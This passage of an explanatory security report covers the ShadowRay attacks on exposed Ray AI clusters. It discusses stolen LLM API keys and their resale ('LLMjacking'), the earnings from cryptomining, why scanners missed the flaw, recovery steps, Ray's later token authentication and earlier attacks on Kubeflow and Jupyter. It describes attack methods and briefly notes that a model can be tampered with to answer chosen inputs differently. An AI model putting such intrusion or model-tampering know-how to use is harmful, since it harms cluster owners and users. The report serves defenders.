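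For the ShadowRay campaign, Oligo established that tokens were exposed but not that anyone had taken them. The evidence of theft was much clearer in 2025, when hackers stole tokens from Salesloft, a company whose AI chatbot handles sales enquiries. Google warned that the hackers had taken valid tokens for hundreds of services connected to Salesloft, including Slack, Amazon's file storage and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many companies then rushed to cancel their tokens before the hackers could use them.

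### What stolen AI tokens are worth

By 2026, criminals had an established market for "LLMjacking", the use of someone else's access to large language models at their expense. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* described a shop that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Sellers have also automated much of the work. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported that the operation behind the shop scanned the internet for unprotected AI services and tested what each one offered before reselling access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers advertising stolen session tokens together with software that checked whether the tokens still worked.

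Cloud logins can be valuable in this market too, because the large cloud companies sell access to AI models. In another case in MITRE's ATLAS data, attackers broke into systems through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials there. They checked which AI models the credentials could use and set up a relay through which they could sell access. MITRE put the potential cost to victims at thousands of dollars a day. An attacker who found similar credentials on a Ray cluster could have done the same.

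*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), the most detailed recent source, reports that at least nine companies that provide tools or computing services for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026. The attackers specifically looked for environment variables that gave access to AI models, the kind of secret that Ray users often store on their clusters.

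Read and McCarthy, of the cloud security company Wiz, traced the use of two stolen keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. The first request, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, failed, but a second, for Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently by a program checking that it still worked.

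Four days after the first test, someone used one of the keys to find out which models were available. Heavy use began a few hours later. Over the next 30 hours, the key received about 800,000 requests, about 90% of which succeeded. Three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models. The traffic ended when the key was disabled. Disabling it during the quiet days after the first test would have avoided almost all of the cost, but an owner looking only for a sudden jump in use would have seen nothing unusual in that period.

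Victims of the October breaches reported other losses on social media. Some users of the coding tool OpenCode said they had received bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and one post alleged that thieves had taken about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored with the hosting company Railway.

The ShadowRay attackers may have had fewer buyers for tokens in early 2024, and Oligo reported no sign that they sold any. But if they copied a long-lived token and its owner never revoked it, they could still have sold it after the market had grown.

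## What was the stolen computing time worth?

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power the attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is the value of the hardware, not what the attackers earned or the owners lost. Mining paid so little in early 2024 that the attackers probably earned far less than 1% of that amount. The one account that Oligo traced probably made less than $200 a day.

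### How a miner earns money

A cryptocurrency records payments in blocks, and its network pays new coins to whoever completes the next block. To complete one, a miner repeatedly runs a one-way calculation on the block's contents, changing a number each time, until the result falls below the network's limit. Nobody can predict which number will work, so the chance of winning depends on how many guesses, called hashes, a machine makes per second. When more machines join, the network lowers the limit, so roughly the same number of coins is split among more machines.

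A single machine mining alone rarely completes a block. Cryptunit's page of mining statistics, *Zephyr (ZEPH)*, lists AMD's EPYC 7601, an older server processor, at 11,900 hashes a second. Judging by its block count, the page dates from about 6 March 2024, when the whole Zephyr network was making about 2.8 billion hashes a second and completing a block every two minutes. Working alone, the processor would have completed a block about once every 325 days.

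Pools make this income steadier. Members prove that their machines are working by sending the pool "shares", which are results that miss the network's limit but meet an easier one. When any member completes a block, the pool takes a fee and divides the coins according to the shares. At Nanopool, one of the pools for Zephyr, a share takes about 480,000 hashes on average, so the same processor would send one about every 40 seconds. Nanopool charges 1%, counts shares over a four-hour period, and by default pays members once their balance reaches one coin. A thief with hundreds of machines can put the same wallet address in every copy of the miner, and the pool adds up the machines' shares.

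### What the three programs mined

The coin determines which hardware is useful. Zephyr suits ordinary processors because its mining algorithm, RandomX, is optimised for them, according to Nanopool's *Coin information*. RandomX makes the miner run short, randomly generated programs, so graphics processors gain little from their ability to work in parallel.

| Program | Coin on the Ray clusters | Best hardware for that coin |
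|---|---|---|
| XMRig | Zephyr, in at least one case | Ordinary processors |
| Java-based miner | Zephyr | Ordinary processors |
| NBMiner | Not reported, possibly Neurai | Graphics processors |

XMRig is the hardest of the three to interpret. The XMRig project describes it as a miner for both ordinary and graphics processors, and one of its four types of calculation, KawPow, suits graphics processors. But in a caption, Oligo describes a copy of XMRig connected to a Zephyr pool, where ordinary processors would have done most of the useful work. The Java program was also connected to a Zephyr pool, Miningocean.

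Oligo did not report which coin NBMiner, the graphics-processor miner, mined on the clusters. NBMiner supports several, including Ravencoin, Ergo and Conflux. One pool address in Oligo's list of indicators is for Neurai, a small cryptocurrency. The pool's operator, 2Miners, says Neurai uses the same KawPow calculation as Ravencoin, so NBMiner may have been mining Neurai, though XMRig could also have done so.

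Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* reported that hackers could use the graphics processors to run all three miners. Running the two that mined Zephyr would have been a poor use of those processors. Three of the six different pool addresses Oligo listed refer to Zephyr or RandomX, and only one refers to Neurai. The list doesn't show how many machines used each pool, but it suggests that ordinary processors mattered more to the attackers than most accounts of the campaign imply.

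### Were scarce graphics processors the motive?

Oligo argued that attackers chose these machines partly because graphics processors (GPUs) were expensive and hard to get. Its report includes a readout from a compromised machine with Nvidia A6000 cards, next to a page from Nvidia's shop listing the same card as out of stock. Most of the GPU models Oligo found on compromised machines were also out of stock.

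The shortage made the processors more valuable to companies that wanted to train models, but it didn't make them better at mining. A KawPow miner, for example, has to load a file into the memory of each card. 2CryptoCalc's *Neurai Mining Profit Calculator XNA* gives the size of Neurai's file as about 1.9 gigabytes. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, which is a large part of its appeal for AI, and the miner would leave most of it unused. To profit from the shortage, the attackers would have had to rent out the stolen processors or train models on them, and Oligo reported neither.

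The 2025 attacks offer some evidence of what such attackers look for. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the later group targeted clusters with Nvidia's A100 graphics processors. Some of the group's programs also checked for at least four ordinary processors, a minimum the group later raised to eight, so it wanted both kinds of hardware. The 2024 attackers may have mined on any cluster that accepted their jobs, with graphics processors as a bonus.

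### Reconstructing the billion-dollar estimate

Oligo published only one price alongside its estimate. It wrote that renting a machine with graphics processors from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, which is $98 an hour. Oligo did not name the machine, but the price fits Amazon's servers with eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, or about 2,100 for the 203 days between the first reported sign of an attack and Oligo's report.

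Few of the compromised machines can have been that expensive if the A6000 was at all typical. An A6000 normally rents for less than an A100, and Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour in 2025. They also valued a compromised cluster of more than a thousand nodes at $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per node. The number of machines needed to reach a billion dollars depends heavily on which of these prices we use:

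| Type of machine | Rental price per year | Machines for a year | Machines for 203 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's most expensive, from Oligo's 2024 report | $858,480 | 1,165 | 2,100 |
| Eight A100s, at 2025 prices | $210,000–$280,000 | 3,600–4,800 | 6,400–8,600 |
| Average node in the large 2025 cluster | $3,000–$4,000 | 250,000–330,000 | 450,000–600,000 |

Oligo's "thousands" of servers could therefore be worth a billion dollars if most of them had several data-centre graphics processors. If 250 clusters each contained a thousand cheap machines, they would also be worth a billion, but that would be 250,000 machines, far more than the "thousands" in the report's title.

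Oligo did not publish the number of machines, their types, the prices it used or the period it covered. It based the total on clusters it had seen "in the last few weeks alone", so it may have left out earlier victims. It also referred to the worth of "machines and compute power", which could mean the cost of buying the hardware, renting it or a mixture of the two. If Oligo used purchase prices, the length of the campaign would not affect the total.

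The estimate also covered machines that "might have been" compromised. The Record left out this qualification and reported that the compromised machines and computing power were worth nearly a billion dollars. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* kept the uncertainty but rounded the figure up to $1 billion.

### How much could mining have paid?

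According to Cryptunit, each Zephyr block paid 11.3 coins in early March 2024, and a coin was worth about $27. With 720 blocks a day, all Zephyr miners together earned about $220,000 a day. Even if the attackers had mined every Zephyr coin for 203 days at that price, they would have made about $45 million, less than 5% of Oligo's estimate. That total is slightly too high if the 11.3 coins were the full reward, because part of each reward went to the project's own funds, according to Zephyr Protocol, the coin's official site.

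A more realistic calculation starts with the 2,100 machines that a billion dollars would rent for 203 days at Amazon's top price. If each machine had two EPYC 7601 processors, and each processor earned about 95 cents a day, they would make about $4,000 a day in total, or roughly $800,000 over the period. Even with newer processors five times as fast, the attackers would have earned about $4 million from hardware that would cost a billion dollars to rent.

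Mining on graphics processors would probably not have closed the gap. An undated snapshot from 2CryptoCalc shows that one older card mining Neurai earned about 23 cents a day. A newer card could earn several times as much, but renting an A100 for a day cost $72 to $96 in 2025. Neurai was also too small for thousands of cards to earn at that rate, since all its miners together earned only about $4,000 a day at the time of the snapshot. The attackers could have earned more from larger coins such as Ravencoin, but Oligo reported no sign that they mined those coins.

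Mining earns only a few dollars on Amazon's best machines, which rent for $2,352 a day, but attackers can still profit because they don't pay the rent.

### The miner in 148th place

Oligo's only direct evidence of income was a mining-pool account that it traced from a miner's command. The account ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners on the leaderboard of the pool, Miningocean, which Oligo noted was in the top 5%. Audacy reported that Gal Elbaz, Oligo's chief technology officer, told Forbes the attackers were using AI infrastructure "to make a lot of money".

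If the leaderboard sorted miners by computing power, the 147 miners ranked above the attacker each had at least as much as the attacker did, so the attacker had at most 1/148 of the pool's total. Cryptunit's March table lists that total in a row for a pool with 3,219 miners, almost the same number as on Oligo's leaderboard. The row doesn't name the pool, but a later copy of Cryptunit's table lists the same fee and minimum payment for Miningocean.

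The pool had about 12% of the network's computing power, so its members together earned about $27,400 a day. The account in 148th place could have earned at most about $185 of that, which would have required the power of almost 200 EPYC 7601 processors. It could have earned much less, because a few very large members may have done most of the pool's work. The average member earned about $8.50 a day, and even an account with a high rank could have earned less than that.

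At $185 a day, the account would have earned about $6,300 in the 34 days between the first miner Oligo noticed and Oligo's report. Over the full 203 days it would have earned less than $38,000. Both figures use the price and pool size from early March, and we don't know when the account started mining or whether its rank changed.

The attackers may have had other accounts, since Oligo found addresses for several pools. Ten accounts of this size would have earned at most about $375,000 in 203 days. This account may also have included machines that had nothing to do with Ray. Oligo did not publish the account's balance or payments, which would have been better evidence than its rank.

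Ranks in different pools are also hard to compare, because the top miner in a small pool can have less computing power than a mid-ranked member of a large one. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the later attackers ranked first among more than 100 miners in a new pool. That rank doesn't necessarily reflect more computing power than 148th place in another pool.

The attackers' profit also depended on when they sold their coins. By 27 May 2026, the price of Zephyr had fallen to about 32 cents, according to Kryptex, another mining pool. At that price, the roughly 230 coins that an account could have mined in 34 days at the maximum rate would have been worth less than $75.

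### What the victims lost

A victim's loss could be many times larger than the attacker's income, or close to nothing. If a company was already paying for a cloud machine that sat idle overnight, a miner running then might have added nothing to the bill. On the company's own hardware, mining would have increased the electricity bill.

The bill could rise quickly if the miner made the cluster grow. An attacker who submitted the miner as Ray tasks that reserved processors could make Ray's autoscaler rent new machines and keep them running. A miner started outside Ray, through a reverse shell, would not have had this effect, because Ray's scheduler would not have counted it as work. Oligo did not explain how the attackers started most of the miners, so we can't tell how often clusters grew this way.

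Miners could also delay the owner's work. Suppose a company trains a model on 16 machines at $98 an hour each, the run should take 100 hours, and a miner slows one machine by a fifth. In many training programs, every machine must finish a step before any can start the next, so the whole run slows to the speed of the affected machine and takes 125 hours. The extra 25 hours would cost the company $39,200, even though the attacker used only part of one machine. On cheaper hardware, the same delay would cost less.

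Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that in 2025, groups competing for processors often shut down legitimate workloads. A company whose training job was shut down would lose any progress since it last saved the model. Oligo did not report such shutdowns in 2024, though Audacy wrote that the miners had diverted processing power from AI training.

Victims also had to pay for the clean-up, which could include rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and checking whether anyone had altered a model. For a company with many cloud accounts, the staff time could easily cost more than the mining. But no victim of the ShadowRay campaign appears to have disclosed a cloud bill, a repair cost or a project delay, and Oligo did not estimate any of these.

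## Why did the intrusions go unnoticed, and what was done afterwards?

Companies often learn about flaws in open-source software from automatic scanners, and many scanners were unlikely to report Ray's missing login. The attackers' jobs also resembled normal work in some ways. But an owner could have found the open port by testing it from outside, and Ray's dashboard listed the jobs the attackers had submitted.

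We don't know how many owners noticed. An engineer who found a miner may have deleted it, closed the port and told nobody outside the company. Oligo Security did not report whether any of the companies it contacted already knew.

### Why scanners missed the flaw

An AI program usually relies on many components that other people wrote. Software composition analysis (SCA) tools list these components and their versions, then check each one against databases of known flaws. When a tool finds a match, it alerts the owner and usually names a safer version to install.

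Scanners could have missed the flaw in Ray because its CVE record was labelled "disputed". According to Oligo, many scanners ignore records with that label. The label means only that someone disagrees with the record, and the CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, doesn't decide who is right. Scanner makers still have a reason to leave out disputed records, because users soon start ignoring a tool that raises too many false alarms. Oligo did not name the scanners or publish a test of them, so we can't tell how many would have missed the flaw.

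Oligo also found that the flaw was missing from OSV, Google's open-source vulnerability database, and asked the maintainers why. A tool that relied only on OSV would have missed it. OSV now includes the flaw and marks it as disputed. The date on its entries, 28 November 2023, is when the CVE became public, so it doesn't contradict Oligo's account.

Even a scanner that included disputed records could have missed many clusters. MITRE's record, as OSV now publishes it, lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that followed the list exactly would have stopped warning about the Jobs API once a company upgraded to 2.8.1, which had the same problem. Scanners also had no safe version to recommend.

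The "disputed" label can't explain why the earliest intrusions went unnoticed, because during about the first two-fifths of the period that Oligo reported, there was no public record of the vulnerability for scanners to use.

After a correct alert, the owner would still have had to check whether the cluster was open to the internet or on a private network, where the missing login did little harm, because the alert would have been the same in both cases.

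### Jobs that looked like ordinary work

Many break-ins leave signs that security teams know to look for, such as repeated failed logins or a crashed program. The ShadowRay attacks left neither, because Ray required no login and the attackers used the same request as legitimate users, which Ray handled normally.

The attackers' activity after they got in could also look normal. Training jobs often keep processors busy for days, so a busy machine was not suspicious in itself. Legitimate jobs also run shell commands, download files and contact outside services. Ray didn't check who submitted a job, so it had no verified name to record, and an engineer who saw an unfamiliar job might have assumed that a colleague had submitted it.

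A victim's security team may not have known that its Ray cluster existed. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, a cloud security company, told VentureBeat that AI was becoming the next "shadow IT", meaning systems that employees set up without the security team's oversight. He also criticised open-source AI projects whose only protection for some critical components was a note at the end of the documentation.

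Some of the jobs were easy to recognise as hostile. The job histories that Oligo examined contained commands to read the password-hash file and open reverse shells, which a training program has no reason to do. The owners could see these commands on the dashboard, but an engineer using it to follow one training run has little reason to read the other entries.

Owners could not rule out a break-in just because the history showed nothing suspicious. Restarts erased the history, and it did not record commands typed into a reverse shell.

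### What an outside scan would have shown

The simplest check was a port scan, in which a computer outside the company's network tries to connect to the cluster. If the dashboard responds, strangers can reach it. The scan takes seconds and doesn't depend on the CVE record or the version of Ray. Censys counted exposed hosts using scans of this kind.

Owners may have found it harder to know which addresses to test than to run the test. Ray clusters can exist for only a few hours and get new addresses each time they start, so a monthly scan could miss them. Reviewing the firewall rules in the company's cloud account would have been more reliable, because a rule that opens port 8265 to the whole internet stays in place between training runs.

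| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SCA scanner | That an affected version of Ray was installed | Versions not on the list, open ports, intrusions |
| Review of firewall rules | A port open to the whole internet | Clusters in accounts nobody reviewed |
| Port scan from outside | A dashboard that strangers could reach | Clusters that were off at the time, past intrusions |
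| Ray's job history | Jobs that strangers had submitted | Erased jobs, commands typed into a reverse shell |
| Monitoring of running programs | Miners and reverse shells | Machines without the monitoring software |

### Oligo's case for runtime monitoring

Oligo wrote that attacks on Ray were "undetectable" with static security tools, which examine code, versions or settings without monitoring a program as it runs. Oligo sells runtime tools, which monitor what a running program does, such as which other programs it starts and where it connects.

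Oligo was right that static tools can't detect an attack in progress, though that is true of attacks on any software. However, it overstated how little these tools could help owners assess their risk. It argued that tools for finding misconfigurations would fail because Anyscale had disputed the CVE. The dispute matters for tools that look up CVE numbers, but a tool that checks firewall rules can report an open port whether or not the flaw has a CVE number. Tenable also released a test for the flaw in April 2024, despite the dispute.

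Runtime monitoring does have advantages once an attacker is inside, because it could detect a reverse shell as it opened or a miner that ran only in memory. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz published screenshots of Oligo's product flagging a reverse shell and a miner that had started from within Ray. These are Oligo's own demonstrations, and they don't include a false alarm rate. That rate matters for Ray in particular because its normal work includes starting programs that no one has run before.

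Oligo's 2025 investigation also gives a better reason to monitor clusters with tools independent of Ray. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while programs were using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory, which the researchers attributed to a hidden miner. An engineer relying on the dashboard would have seen spare capacity. Oligo's 2024 report doesn't describe such concealment.

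An owner with limited time would have done best to close the port first, because that takes little effort and shuts out every attacker who depends on it. Monitoring is more useful against attackers who are already inside or who get in another way, such as with a stolen SSH key.

### What Oligo, OpenAI and Slack did

Oligo wrote that it had notified "numerous companies", given them further details and helped them fix the problem. It did not publish how many it contacted, when, or how many responded. A cluster's address often doesn't identify its owner, so Oligo probably could not reach some victims.

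Reporting stolen credentials to the services that issued them avoids this difficulty, because a service can cancel credentials without finding the cluster they came from. Oligo reported all the compromised OpenAI tokens it had found through OpenAI's bug-bounty programme. OpenAI could then have disabled the tokens or warned their owners, but neither company appears to have announced what happened to the tokens. Oligo did not say whether it had made similar reports to Stripe, Hugging Face or Slack.

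Slack's only known response is a statement to Forbes in which its spokesperson expressed sympathy. It is unclear from the part Audacy quoted whether Slack looked for the exposed tokens, cancelled any or contacted the affected customers.

### Anyscale's port checker

Anyscale responded on 27 March 2024, the day after Oligo's report, with a tool that let owners test whether their clusters were open to the internet. The company did not change its mind about the vulnerability, although VentureBeat's statement that it had "initially" disputed it could suggest otherwise. Anyscale still described the affected clusters as misconfigured, and the CVE record was still labelled "disputed" in October 2026.

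To use the tool, called the Open Ports Checker, the owner runs a small program on one of the cluster's nodes. The program gets a list of the ports in use from Ray and sends it to Anyscale's server on the internet. The server tries to connect to each port at the address the list came from, and reports whether any connection succeeded. Anyscale wrote that the tool worked with all versions of Ray, and recommended running it on the head node and, for a more thorough test, on every worker node. Owners who didn't want to contact Anyscale's server could run their own.

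The checker could return "OK" for an exposed cluster. If a company's firewall accepts connections on port 80 and passes them to Ray on port 8265, the checker tests port 8265 from outside, gets no answer and reports no open ports, even though anyone can reach Ray through port 80. Anyscale warned about this kind of error. The same could presumably happen if the cluster sent traffic from one public address and received traffic at another, because the server tests only the address that contacted it.

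A warning could be a false alarm, because the server detects that something answered but doesn't check whether it is Ray or requires a login. An owner whose dashboard was behind a password-protected proxy could get the same warning as one who had left it open. To check a warning, the next step was to open the address from an outside computer.

The result also applied only to the time of the test. An owner who had closed the port that morning would get an "OK" even if attackers had been using the cluster since September.

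Anyscale planned to build the checks into Ray 2.11, which it expected to release that April. This would make the checks easier to find, but owners would still have to know there was something to check. Anyscale also said it might collect the addresses and open ports sent to its server to learn how common the misconfigurations were. It could have used those records to produce another count of exposed clusters, limited to owners who ran the tool, but it does not seem to have published one.

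### What a victim had to do after closing the port

Oligo mostly advised companies on prevention, recommending firewall rules, a proxy with a login, continuous monitoring and binding the dashboard to a private address. It also published the attackers' known addresses, domains and file fingerprints so that companies could search their logs for them. But a company could find none of these and still have had an intruder, especially if more than one group was involved. The published advice didn't include a recovery plan, though the necessary steps follow from what the attackers could do on a cluster.

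Closing the port stopped strangers from submitting new jobs through it, but programs already running and any open reverse shell could continue, so the owner had to block outgoing traffic too.

It was best to do this before restarting anything, and to save the job history and a list of the running programs first. Killing the miner and rebooting would have fixed the visible problem but destroyed the best evidence of what else the intruder had done.

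After saving that evidence, the owner had to work out what a job on the cluster could have read. This included every environment variable and credentials file, the command history, and any passwords or files accessible through the machine's cloud role. The owner had to replace every secret among these, even if there was no sign that anyone had taken it.

Owners had to cancel the old token as well as create a new one, because many services allow several at once. For SSH keys, they had to remove the matching public key from disk images as well as from the machines. They could then check each service's logs for any use of the old credentials from an unfamiliar address since the port first opened.

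New secrets were safe only on clean machines, because an intruder with root access can leave hidden programs behind and alter the tools an engineer would use to find them. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found malicious programs named after Linux kernel processes, which an engineer might easily overlook. Rebuilding a machine is more reliable than trying to clean it, provided the copy used is clean. A disk image saved in January 2024 could contain whatever an attacker had installed the previous autumn.

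Owners also had to check their cloud accounts. An intruder who had used Ray's broad default permissions to start another machine could have kept using it after the owner deleted the cluster. Owners therefore had to account for every running machine, including those in regions their company didn't normally use.

Models were harder to check than machines. If the owner had recorded a model's checksum (a short value calculated from a file's contents) before the port was open, they could calculate it again, and a match would show that the model was unchanged. Without a checksum, the owner needed an earlier copy from storage that the cluster could not write to. Testing the model's accuracy was a weaker check, because an attacker can change how a model responds to a few chosen inputs without affecting its average score.

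The hardest case was a model that the company had trained while the cluster was exposed, because there was no clean version to compare it with. The company might have had to check the training data for changes and then train the model again. For a large model, this could cost far more than the rest of the recovery. Oligo found no altered models, so many owners could reasonably have decided that the chance of tampering did not justify the cost.

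### Did the attacks stop?

Gal Elbaz of Oligo called the campaign "active" when the company disclosed it in March 2024, and attackers were still using the same open interface in 2025.

Lumelsky and Elbaz investigated a 2025 operation that Oligo calls ShadowRay 2.0, which may have begun in September 2024. Each compromised Ray cluster spread the attackers' programs by sending jobs to other clusters around the world. The attackers limited their processor use to about 60% to attract less attention. They also installed a tool for overloading websites with traffic. Some of their code appeared to come from a language model. GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had moved their programs to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours. Removing the accounts disrupted the operation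 but left the clusters exposed.

In 2026, SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* described malware found on 28 April that submits jobs to exposed Ray clusters to steal credentials and spread. It does not mine cryptocurrency.

### A login for Ray

Ray gained built-in authentication in version 2.52.0, which Anyscale released on 26 November 2025, one day short of two years after Bishop Fox published its advisory. Emre Saglam had announced the change a few days earlier on Anyscale's blog, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025).

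The new system uses a single token as a shared password. The owner sets it when the cluster starts, and every node and every user's program needs a copy. Ray rejects requests without the right token, whether through the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client. Most communication between the nodes requires it too.

In version 2.52.0, however, this protection was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave the default a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, because anyone who could reach an unprotected cluster could still run code on it. An owner who upgraded and assumed Ray now had a login would have been no safer from the attacks Oligo had reported.

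The same release also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw that is easy to confuse with the missing login. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers, even if the port was closed to the internet. A malicious web page in the developer's browser could send a job to Ray because the browser was on the same machine. Ray checked how the browser identified itself in order to block such requests, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that identification. The attack also required DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a program on the developer's computer as part of the attacker's website.

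CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2025-62593, a browser-based flaw in Ray, to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Coverage such as SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) described a critical, actively exploited flaw that let attackers run code, which a reader could easily mistake for the flaw in the ShadowRay campaign. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, wrote that upgrading was enough to fix the browser-based flaw. In the ShadowRay campaign, however, strangers ran jobs on exposed clusters, and upgrading to 2.52.0 did not by itself prevent this, since token authentication was still optional that August.

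By November 2026, Ray had started to turn on authentication by default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for local clusters, which a developer's script starts on one machine. If someone starts a head node by hand, Ray uses a token only if the machine already has one. Otherwise the cluster starts without authentication and Ray logs a warning.

Ray 2.61 is due to extend token authentication by default to all clusters. According to the development version of Ray's documentation, a head node will then not start without a token unless the owner has turned authentication off. Ray's tool for launching clusters in the cloud will create a token and copy it to each node, so owners who use a template will get authentication even if they don't know they need it. Older clusters will stay as they are until someone upgrades them or turns authentication on.

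A token doesn't make it safe to open the port to everyone. Ray sends the token over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it. The token also never expires, and each node normally keeps it in a plain text file that an intruder's job may be able to read. A victim who rebuilds a compromised cluster therefore has to replace the Ray token along with all the others.

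## Was this the first attack on AI infrastructure?

Attackers were mining cryptocurrency on machine-learning clusters more than three years before the earliest reported sign of an attack on Ray. Oligo Security did claim a first, but its claim was narrower than many retellings of it. The claim's accuracy depends largely on whether Ray's lack of a login counts as a vulnerability.

### What Oligo claimed

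Oligo Security called its discovery the "first known instance" of attackers exploiting AI workloads "in the wild", and specified that they had got in through vulnerabilities in "modern AI infrastructure".

In that sentence, "known" limits the claim to publicly disclosed attacks, and "in the wild" excludes researchers' demonstrations, such as Bishop Fox's tests. AI workloads are the jobs of training, deploying and running models, so breaking into an AI company's email wouldn't count. Tricking a chatbot wouldn't count either, because the claim is about infrastructure. "Through vulnerabilities" excludes break-ins that depended on a stolen password or an owner's mistake.

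"Modern" is the hardest word to apply because Oligo did not define it. The paper that introduced Ray dates from 2017, so "modern" can't mean only software that was new in 2024.

Oligo itself dropped some of these limits. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the report under the title "ShadowRay: First Known Attack Campaign Targeting AI Workloads Actively Exploited In The Wild", which mentions neither vulnerabilities nor infrastructure. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz again left out both. MITRE ATT&CK kept most of the original sentence but omitted "modern" and attributed the claim to "security researchers", citing only Oligo. The shorter versions are easier to disprove, because any earlier attack on machines running AI would be a counterexample.

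### Mining on Kubeflow in 2020 and 2021

Kubeflow is an open-source toolkit for running machine learning on Kubernetes. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes an attack from that April, when the company's cloud security team saw the same suspicious container image appear on many clusters. The image ran the XMRig miner. Microsoft reported "tens" of affected clusters.

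Microsoft inferred that the attackers got in through Kubeflow dashboards exposed to the internet. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, and many had a workspace called "anonymous", the default name Kubeflow suggests when someone first opens its dashboard. By default, people could reach the dashboard only from inside the cluster or through a tunnel, but some owners had changed a setting that put it on the internet, probably for convenience. Anyone who found it could then start a container, either by choosing their own image for a new notebook server or by running code in a notebook that had permission to start more containers.

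Microsoft also explained that attackers would choose these clusters because machines used for machine learning are often powerful and sometimes have graphics processors. Oligo gave much the same reason four years later.

In a second campaign, in late May 2021, attackers started containers on various clusters at the same time, according to *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021). Weizman, a Microsoft security researcher, concluded that they had scanned for clusters in advance and kept a list of targets. The containers used genuine images of TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, from its official account. The mining instructions were in the command each container ran at startup, so a company that checked only where its images came from would have found nothing wrong.

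The attackers used Kubeflow Pipelines, a feature for running a series of machine-learning steps, to start at least two cryptocurrency miners on each cluster, XMRig for the ordinary processors and Ethminer for the graphics processors. They also ran a container that checked what hardware was available.

This closely resembles the attacks on Ray. In both cases, outsiders found an exposed dashboard and ran miners through a normal feature for submitting work. Weizman's evidence that the attackers wanted graphics processors is clearer than Oligo's, since every cluster received a miner made for those processors. The attacks differed mainly in scale and in what else the attackers did. Neither Microsoft report describes reverse shells or stolen passwords, and neither gives a total as high as Oligo's hundreds of clusters.

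### Open Jupyter notebooks

A Jupyter notebook is a web page where people write code, run it and see the results next to their notes. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) describes Jupyter as the main interface between AI researchers and supercomputers at academic institutions, and warns that attacks on it could expose trained models and training data. People also use notebooks for work unrelated to AI, such as charting a shop's sales, so an attack on a notebook is a less certain precedent than an attack on Kubeflow.

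Aqua Security's *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools*, from about 2022, reports finding 10,000 notebooks visible on the internet, 70 of which let anyone in without a login. Attackers used decoy notebooks set up by the company to run miners, open reverse shells and, in one case, encrypt files for ransom. A group called TeamTNT collected passwords and access keys, and sent information from the cloud provider's metadata service to its own server. Bishop Fox later used the same kind of service to get cloud credentials from a Ray cluster.

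Attacks on decoys show what criminals were trying to do, but not that any company was harmed. Aqua Security also found more than 70 exposed servers running JupyterLab, a fuller version of the notebook interface. Most had no login and already contained malware. Cloud Security Alliance's *SCARLETEEL 2.0*, a reprint of a Sysdig report from mid-2023, describes an attack on a real victim. The attackers broke into JupyterLab containers on a Kubernetes cluster, gained administrator access to the victim's Amazon account and started new machines there to run miners.

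The best evidence of credential theft comes from another decoy. *Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes an attacker who opened a terminal in a notebook run by the security company Cado and typed commands for a little over three minutes. The attacker then installed malware that mined cryptocurrency, searched for Amazon and Google cloud credentials, and sent them out through Telegram. Cado had planted fake Amazon credentials that triggered an alert when used, and the attacker tried them soon afterwards. Oligo published no comparable evidence for Ray.

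Qubitstrike may not have come first, however. Bill's report on it appeared on 18 October 2023, five months before Oligo's report on Ray, but the earliest sign of an attack on Ray that Oligo reported was from 43 days before Bill's report. Bill did not say when the Qubitstrike attack happened.

| Attack | Reported | Where researchers saw it | Way in | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow, first campaign (Microsoft) | June 2020 | Tens of clusters | Dashboard made public by its owner | Mined cryptocurrency |
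| Kubeflow, second campaign (Weizman) | June 2021 | Various clusters, no total given | Exposed dashboard | Mined on both kinds of processor |
| Jupyter attacks (Aqua Security) | About 2022 | Decoys and infected public servers | Mostly misconfigured notebooks | Mined, opened reverse shells, stole credentials, encrypted files |
| SCARLETEEL 2.0 (Cloud Security Alliance) | Mid-2023 | A victim's cluster and cloud account | JupyterLab containers | Stole cloud credentials, mined |
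| Qubitstrike (Bill) | October 2023 | A decoy | Exposed notebook | Mined, stole and tried cloud credentials |
| ShadowRay (Oligo Security) | March 2024 | Hundreds of clusters | Exposed Jobs API | Mined, opened reverse shells, read password files |

### Did the attackers exploit a vulnerability?

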